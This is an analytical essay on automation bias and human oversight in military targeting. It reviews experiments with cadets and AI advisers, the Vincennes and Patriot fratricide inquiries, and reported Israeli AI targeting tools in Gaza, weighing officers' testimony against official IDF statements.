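The gap between sources could also have closed because participants came to doubt the human officers' information more, rather than the software's less. If only the second experiment supplied the extra data, as the reader's comment suggests, the comparison is between two experiments that may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning participants within one experiment to see the data or not would be a cleaner test.

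A good explanation should sometimes make people approve fewer strikes. An operator who learned that a high score was based on frequent changes of telephone could object that displaced families change telephones too. Researchers could test this by including nominations like this one and comparing how many people reject them with and without the explanation.

Other explanations may do harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research which found that the best designs get people to engage critically with a program's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also covers only the evidence that the system displays. If it lists three intercepted calls but omits a fourth that contradicts them, even a careful reader will trust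 the advice more without knowing about the evidence against it.

### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and her colleagues did include wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, of the 529 they had invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. They drew this comparison group from Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

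Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or change it. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still being tested and trained. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

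To measure errors, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, all advised rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
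| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues also report lower overall switching rates (6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public) and don't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers between half and two thirds as often as the public did. Cadets were also less than half as likely to adopt a wrong answer from the algorithm, a statistically significant difference.

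These figures probably understate the cadets' advantage. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. The cadets were right more often in the practice rounds, so they would have had more opportunities to be misled. If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds, and half the advice was wrong, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10 per cent of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent. This estimate is rough because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones.

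Kahn and colleagues count the rounds in the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as averse as the public. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore appears to include every round in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's already correct answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion.

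On the same rough assumptions, cadets refused to correct a wrong answer in about half of the rounds where the algorithm could have helped them, and the public did so in about four fifths. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. The paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is also doubtful as a comparison of counts, because most of the cadets' responses counted as refusals were probably agreements.

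### Confidence, knowledge and training

The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's credentials than to whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in training. They changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the matched public sample, neither the adviser's credentials nor whether it was human made a significant difference.

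Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well calibrated, because people should rely more on a properly tested system. That is a sensible general habit, but in this experiment the researchers made advice right or wrong at random, so the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets responded to a claim about testing that they could not verify. The same habit could lead to wrongful engagements if a force told its operators that a program was thoroughly tested when nobody had tested it against local vehicles or the enemy's decoys.

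This result may differ from the Israeli one because the tasks differed. In the West Point scenario, a cadet who misidentified an aircraft harmed nobody, while the Israeli participants had to consider collateral damage and preferred a human source most strongly when that damage was high. People may object more to a machine's involvement in a decision to kill civilians than to its help in identifying aircraft. The Israeli study was also much larger, so it could have detected a smaller preference.

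Knowledge of AI might explain why the cadets did better. Their average score on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn's earlier nine-country survey, found that AI background had a large but nonlinear effect. People with the least background were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little more tended to trust them too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators perform worse, by turning their suspicion of algorithms into overconfidence in them.

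In the West Point comparison, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for each person's group. But the model allowed only a steady rise or fall with background, so it could easily have missed a rise that levels off. The result therefore doesn't confirm the curve, but it gives little reason to abandon it.

The armed forces are most interested in training as an explanation. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that the study suggests training "could be effective" against automation bias. He adds that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the average military today.

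The headline goes further than the evidence, because nobody trained one group of cadets and left another untrained for comparison. West Point selects its students, and the cadets in the study were much better at the task than the public, who scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who cannot identify an aircraft have good reason to take advice from anyone who claims to be able to. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence against skill being the whole explanation. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became more familiar in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the aircraft task doesn't depend on technological knowledge, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

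An army could test, at fairly low cost, whether practising with a program that makes realistic errors reduces automation bias. It could randomly assign half of a new intake to this practice, then test everyone on a different program. The test would also need to record how often people accept correct advice, because training operators to reject all advice would eliminate automation bias too.

### Three months with a robot adviser

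In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months, whereas participants in survey experiments meet theirs for a few minutes. Forty-one cadets had a humanoid robot and 21 had a human, and both kinds of adviser helped with intelligence gathering, threat analysis and target validation in a simulated command centre. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. These ranged from losing all the soldiers and no civilians, with about six million deaths, to losing all the civilians and no soldiers, with about four million deaths. The three options in between divided the losses.

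The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, and on average the group moved towards accepting more civilian deaths. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice. About a third of all 62 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they began, and one ended up less protective.

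The robot changed the minds of 49 per cent of the cadets it advised, and the human 48 per cent. The groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. But the robot clearly had some influence, even though several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. General distrust of machines, which surveys often measure, may therefore poorly predict whether a particular recommendation will change someone's mind.

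It is less certain how much the advice itself caused the changes. No group answered the question a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again. Everyone also received the two recommendations in the same order. The strong return towards protecting civilians could be an effect of the second recommendation, or the cadets could have returned to their original values once someone gave them permission.

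The dilemma included no rules of engagement (ROE), but some cadets applied their own, writing that civilians should not die in a military engagement or that soldiers had signed up for the risk. Under actual ROE, an order to spare civilians would have ruled out the adviser's first recommendation before anyone compared death tolls. Presenting a forbidden option as the one with the fewest deaths encourages people to reopen a question the rules have already settled. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends that such systems show competing values side by side. For decisions under ROE, removing forbidden options would be safer still, provided that someone kept the list of prohibitions up to date.

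### Orders to a gunner from three voices

An adviser can also give instructions during an engagement. The US Army wants a fighting vehicle that can operate with two crew members instead of four, so a gunner may one day take directions from a machine. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (2023), Camacho, Bolton and colleagues tested how people respond to such directions. The participants, tested at the University of Virginia, were five students, five officer trainees and four serving soldiers. Each heard directions from a human, a small humanoid robot and an automated computer voice. In each of 54 scenarios, they had 20 seconds to decide whether to click a mouse to fire at armed robots or drones. The researchers warned them that some directions might be wrong.

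Participants identified the enemy correctly at least 98 per cent of the time and made the right decision about firing 93 to 97 per cent of the time, whichever voice they heard. The military participants did slightly better, averaging 17.3, apparently out of 18, compared with 16.8 for the students. Soldiers and officer trainees waited for the full command before firing, while nearly all the students ignored the directions and fired as they saw fit.

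In one scenario, the technology told participants to fire a heavy machine gun at an enemy within 1,000 metres of friendly troops, and trained participants recognised that they should not. All the soldiers said they recognised when not to shoot, but some fired anyway. One of them correctly identified an enemy and shot it although it was unarmed. A better adviser or a clearer explanation might not have stopped these soldiers, because their problem was neither trust in the machine nor a failure to see the target.

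The study can't support much more than that. It was a class project run on presentation slides, and the robot malfunctioned in 96 of its 252 scenarios. Camacho and colleagues report in the abstract that workload was lowest with the robot and highest with the human, but they state the reverse in part of the results section. In the subtitle they present the study as a measure of compliance with directives, but they report accuracy and do not say how often participants obeyed each voice when it was wrong.

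### Volume, pressure and the default

The participants in all of these studies made few decisions. The West Point cadets classified ten aircraft, the cadets with the robot adviser answered one dilemma three times, and the Virginia participants fired or held fire for about 18 minutes. None of them worked through nominations in twelve-hour shifts, day after day, with a program that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, but the advice in their own experiment was wrong about half the time.

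An AI system can also lead to more strikes even when staff are averse to its advice, because it can nominate so many more targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If staff approved every human nomination but only 30 per cent of the machine's, the machine would still lead to more strikes in a week than the human process would in a year. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue on theoretical grounds that this capacity threatens restraint even when every target is lawful, because armed forces have often held back partly for lack of targets or of the means to attack them. One response they consider is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This threshold would resemble the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, except that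 it would be set by law and a commander could not raise it.

Researchers have paid little attention to deadlines. The West Point study varied the time limit between ten and seven seconds, but Kahn and colleagues do not report how often people followed advice under each. In the Virginia study, everyone finished within the 20-second limit. The Israeli results could be accurate even if the reports from Gaza of checks that lasted only seconds, which Fortune (2024) could not verify, are also accurate, though the two may seem to conflict. A person who distrusts an algorithm when considering a single strike may still approve its hundredth nomination of the day, because he would have to explain a rejection and the next nomination is already waiting.

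Other people could also push an operator to follow the program. The survey participants answered individually, and no superior complained if they approved too few strikes. Kahn and colleagues recognise that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this through experiments with teams. An operator who follows such a procedure may doubt the program and still obey his commander, so training him to be sceptical would not be enough, as is also the case when his workload is heavy.

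Which answer stands by default may matter most. In the West Point experiment, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and that answer stood unless they changed it. Both groups kept their first answer most of the time, which Kahn and colleagues note may partly reflect confidence in it. This reluctance to change protected participants from bad advice. With a human on the loop, the machine's answer stands unless the operator intervenes, so the same reluctance would leave its mistakes uncorrected. An armed force could copy the experiment by requiring operators to record their own identification before they see the program's. But that takes time, and it cannot work when the program chooses which of a thousand tracks the operator will look at.

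## Air-defence errors in 1988 and 2003

Nobody's life depended on the answers in the experiments described so far. Air-defence crews have to judge whether an approaching object is about to kill them, and its speed limits how long they have to decide. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Inquiries into these losses can show how each error arose, but not whether automation makes such errors more or less common, because nobody can rerun the events without it.

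### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. It carried the Aegis combat system, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track many objects at once. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), using the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

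| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | Events on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter; a gun jammed |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
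| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser heard repeated reports that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people aboard.

The captain had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats, because he considered them the more immediate danger. After one gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell off the consoles in the control room. The ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, so the captain waited until it was ten miles closer than the range at which he had first planned to fire. At about 380 knots, that gave him roughly 95 more seconds. The new information that reached him during the delay was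 false, and he shot down the airliner.

### Correct data and false reports

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, and that it sent only a civilian identification code. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, while any aircraft can use Mode III. The airliner was replying in Mode III, but the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

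The investigators traced this code to the way he had set his equipment. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone from which his IFF display picked up replies stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner, but the ship's equipment made it easy for him to do so himself.

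The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Operators could read the altitude on small displays at their own consoles, but the large screens in front of the captain couldn't show it in real time. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing height. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and towards the end he was shouting. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The investigators also considered the simpler explanation that the coordinator may have read out the falling range and others mistook it for altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself.

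The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the display at his own console. He later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." He relied on his colleagues and ignored the machine, so this was not automation bias. The investigation put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. That was too short for a thorough check but long enough to glance at the altitude on his display, so time pressure does not explain why he didn't look.

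Several of the crew also misremembered the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet, which it reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck. The investigators couldn't recover what the captain and his adviser had displayed on their consoles, so they had to rely on testimony for that. An inquiry that relies on operators' memories of a strike could repeat their mistakes. The first public account was also wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor.

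The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Two of them judged it to be a regular passenger flight, and their captain decided it was not a threat. The available data could therefore support the right conclusion. But the crew of the Sides had an easier decision, because their ship was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and outside the gunfight, and the airliner was not heading towards them.

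### What the rules said about hostile intent

American commanders in the Gulf had received revised ROE after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987. The revision made clear that they could act on hostile intent without waiting to be shot at. Fogarty found that the captain had stayed within the ROE, given the information he received, and recommended no change to the rules. The published report omits almost all of the ROE text, so outsiders can't check that finding.

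Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither error had been critical. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

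Crowe's argument is about what the rules permitted and Crist's is about why the captain fired, so both could be right. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain already believed it was an approaching F-14 that was ignoring his warnings, but he held fire. By ten miles, he had also heard that it was diving. The evidence doesn't show whether the shorter distance or the reported dive changed his mind.

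The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fighting. On that view, an unidentified aircraft near a battle had to prove that it was harmless, and the airliner had little chance of doing so. Silence is good evidence of hostility only if harmless aircraft usually answer, but the airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. The ship's warnings also failed to make clear which aircraft they were for.

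The crew's recent experience may have made the silence seem more threatening. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But the aircraft that crews challenged were not representative of the traffic around them, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in a single week that July.

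### Patriot's classification of the Tornado

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot air-defence system's two operating modes. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where the same logic is more likely to misclassify an object.

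When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage every step, and crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the Army came to trust the mode too much because it was satisfied with the results.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the symbol on the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. These details come from the British Ministry of Defence's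 *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had set very broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. In signal detection terms, the programmers had set a low threshold, which made the system more likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

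The missing IFF reply gave the crew little independent confirmation, because the computer had already counted it as a sign of a missile. An aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes might not have saved this aircraft, because there is no firm evidence that it answered any IFF query during its mission.

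Other safeguards were missing too. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The officers who planned the aircraft's return route had not allowed for where Patriot batteries could fire. The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

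It isn't clear whether the crew actively authorised the launch. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode, in which the crew would only have had to let the system fire.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. The system could then classify a track as hostile but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a chance to check the classification.

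Hawley describes how this arrangement failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who controlled several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed missile's expected position and detected an F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) dates the incident to 2 April 2003 and names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

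The standby order had changed the default from firing to holding fire, but only while the launchers stayed on standby. The tactical director either didn't know that making them ready would restore the original default or forgot it under pressure. He removed the only restraint on the system without realising that he was deciding to fire.

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was there | Airliner, climbing | Friendly aircraft, descending | Friendly aircraft near a false track |
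| Machine's classification | None; Aegis could not identify aircraft types | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What people believed | A diving F-14 | The machine's classification | That a missile might be coming |
| Identification evidence | No answer to warnings; code probably from another aircraft | No IFF reply; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Not described by Hawley |
| Time to decide | 3 min 40 s after the captain became aware | About 1 min | Not given by Hawley |
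| Decision to fire | The captain's | The crew's, by approval or by not intervening | None intended |

The Vincennes crew should have trusted the machine's altitude figures more, and the Patriot crews should have trusted its classifications less. A general instruction to rely on the system more, or less, would therefore have prevented one kind of error at the risk of causing the other. Each crew needed a quick check that didn't depend on the source it already believed. On the Vincennes, the adviser had such a check available at his console. The crew that shot down the Tornado had none because its battery had deployed without its full communications equipment.

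### Following the rules and hitting the wrong target

The Ministry of Defence states that the battery crew who engaged the Tornado, killing two allies, complied with the self-defence ROE then in force. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, likewise told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004). The Board nevertheless concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

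When ROE permit force against whatever a computer classifies as a missile, the classification criteria become part of the rules in practice. A programmer who broadens the criteria lets a crew shoot at more aircraft, although the written ROE stay the same. American commanders may not loosen their superiors' ROE, and requiring those superiors' approval to loosen the software's criteria would be consistent with that. Officers could also have limited the damage by writing rules that required a second source of identification whenever the tactical situation allowed one.

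On the Vincennes, the investigation judged the captain by what his crew had told him. This standard is fair to him, but it means a ship can comply with its ROE even when its own computers hold information that contradicts its reasons for firing. Crist tried to hold the adviser responsible for this discrepancy by issuing him a letter of censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because he saw no culpable conduct, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

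The usual question about compliance fits the F/A-18 case least well, because the tactical director didn't think he was ordering an attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the interceptor could still be aborted. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He doesn't describe the evidence the board thought should have alerted the director, so it is hard to say who was right.

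### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF listening zone follow the selected aircraft. He also called for training that included simulated airliners, and for warnings that identified more precisely which aircraft the ship was addressing. These proposals dealt with how people received and used information, in keeping with his view that the ROE needed no change.

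After the second Patriot loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The units did not fire again during the campaign. No more ballistic missiles came either, so it is unknown whether the new rule would have left troops undefended. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

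The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley reports that the Army didn't substantially lengthen the training, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script.

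### Supervising a machine that seldom fails

Hawley argues that these mistakes follow from the job automation leaves to people. An operator who used to control each engagement now watches a system do it. Long periods without a problem make him less vigilant and less inclined to check, and he loses practice at the work the machine has taken over. When something unusual happens, he needs time to understand it, and in air defence he may have only a minute. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help after the losses, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

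Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, so having a person at the controls doesn't guarantee human control. He considers automation necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and warns that operators who interfere too much can also cause failures. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the system, to train on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and to have a say in the system's design while it can still be changed.

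The Patriot losses support this argument's claims about misplaced trust better than its claims about failing vigilance. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track and responded as they had been trained to, and the Board of Inquiry did not describe them as bored or inattentive. Hawley's remedy also fits his diagnosis poorly. He calls for much more expertise but says that he no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be. If people can't stay alert through months of uneventful watches, better training may help them interpret an alarm without making them more alert.

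Patriot was also less reliable than it may have seemed to its crews. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, an error rate of 18 per cent, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be much higher or lower. A crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing a mistake and still face a substantial chance of error when it identified a target.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a later study of 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated, extends Hawley's concern beyond Patriot. It finds that armed forces have generally handed tasks over to such systems gradually, and argues that this has lowered the standard of human control that states treat as acceptable. The systems studied include the Buk and Tor-M1, which were involved in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 respectively. The study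 notes that most countries' ROE are unavailable or change with the situation. The crew of a system that can fire automatically may have orders never to let it do so, and the manufacturer's description won't include those orders.

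## High-volume targeting in Gaza and Iran

Officers who plan air strikes on buildings, or on people in their homes, seldom have to decide within a minute, as a Patriot crew may, because most of their targets aren't about to attack anyone. They can still run short of time if software nominates targets faster than they can check them, or if their superiors keep demanding more targets. Israeli officers described both problems in Gaza after October 2023, and the pace of the US campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same worry. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers, official denials and public remarks by generals. It gives less precise detail than the experiments about what each reviewer did, but it concerns real strikes.

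### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call investigated two programs. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It also quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army's AI-based targeting unit produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with the 50 a year that staff had once created. Each target file gave the likely number of civilian deaths from an attack. Under a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file showed five or fewer likely civilian deaths. American forces used the non-combatant casualty cut-off value in a similar way.

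+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war. By their account, Lavender learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Staff chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home, and the air force bombed the home, usually at night.

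The officers said that Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program was right for 90 per cent of them, and the army approved the use of its lists wholesale. From then on, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or the program's reasons for listing someone. For suspected junior militants, reviewers only had to confirm that the target was a man, for example from his voice, on the assumption that the groups' military wings have no female members. One officer said this check took him about 20 seconds.

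Such a check can catch women the program marked by mistake, but the reviewer cannot use it to tell a male militant from a male civilian. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. A reviewer who heard a man's voice on that phone would approve the strike.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The base-rate effect described earlier applies, because those 3,700 are less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The air force did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

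The true error rate may have been higher than 10 per cent. According to +972, the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing. B. also said that staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when staff defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender's 37,000 names had included all of them, the other 19 per cent or so would have been errors, unless they were members of Islamic Jihad or fell under a broader definition of membership.

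Officers also described looser limits on civilian deaths. Two said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, whereas it had previously permitted none. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100. B. said the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again.

The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the wholesale use of Lavender's lists reportedly began about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the tracking programs did not include everyone on the list until some weeks later, so it is unclear how many strikes resulted from the 20-second check. The Guardian's coverage is not independent corroboration because, according to Fortune, +972 had shared the officers' accounts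 with it.

### Israel's account of its procedures

The Israeli military rejects these reports. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) calls it completely false that AI selects targets autonomously or that forces use these tools to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. It says that officers may not treat a person as a target just because he appears in Lavender. Under the IDF's standing procedure, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must also assess expected civilian harm for each strike individually, and may not approve strikes by category.

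In its response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre. According to +972, which obtained footage, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

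Most of the IDF's statements describe what its directives require, while the officers describe what staff did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff ignored the directives. But they conflict on who chose the shortcut, because the officers say the army approved it. The directives in force in October and November 2023 could settle this, along with computer logs of which files reviewers opened before they approved a name.

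### Failed checks, looser rules or too little time

One possible explanation of the officers' reports is that reviewers failed to apply the rules. If the IDF's procedure applied to junior militants in those weeks, an officer who approved a name after hearing a voice broke it. Automation bias could have contributed, since B. said staff checked more at first and stopped once the program seemed accurate. But he also said the brief check became the protocol. *Black Box Warfare* offers some further evidence against simple deference, because its Israeli participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software.

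There is better evidence that the rules themselves became looser. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based, according to Country News, on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to select or vet targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises the investigation's main finding, that mid-ranking officers received authority to strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk. The Jerusalem Post adds that on some earlier occasions officers could risk up to five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had kept to the law. The IDF told the Guardian that its *legal* policy on who counts as a target did not change during the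 war. The two statements are consistent, because ROE can become looser without any change in the law.

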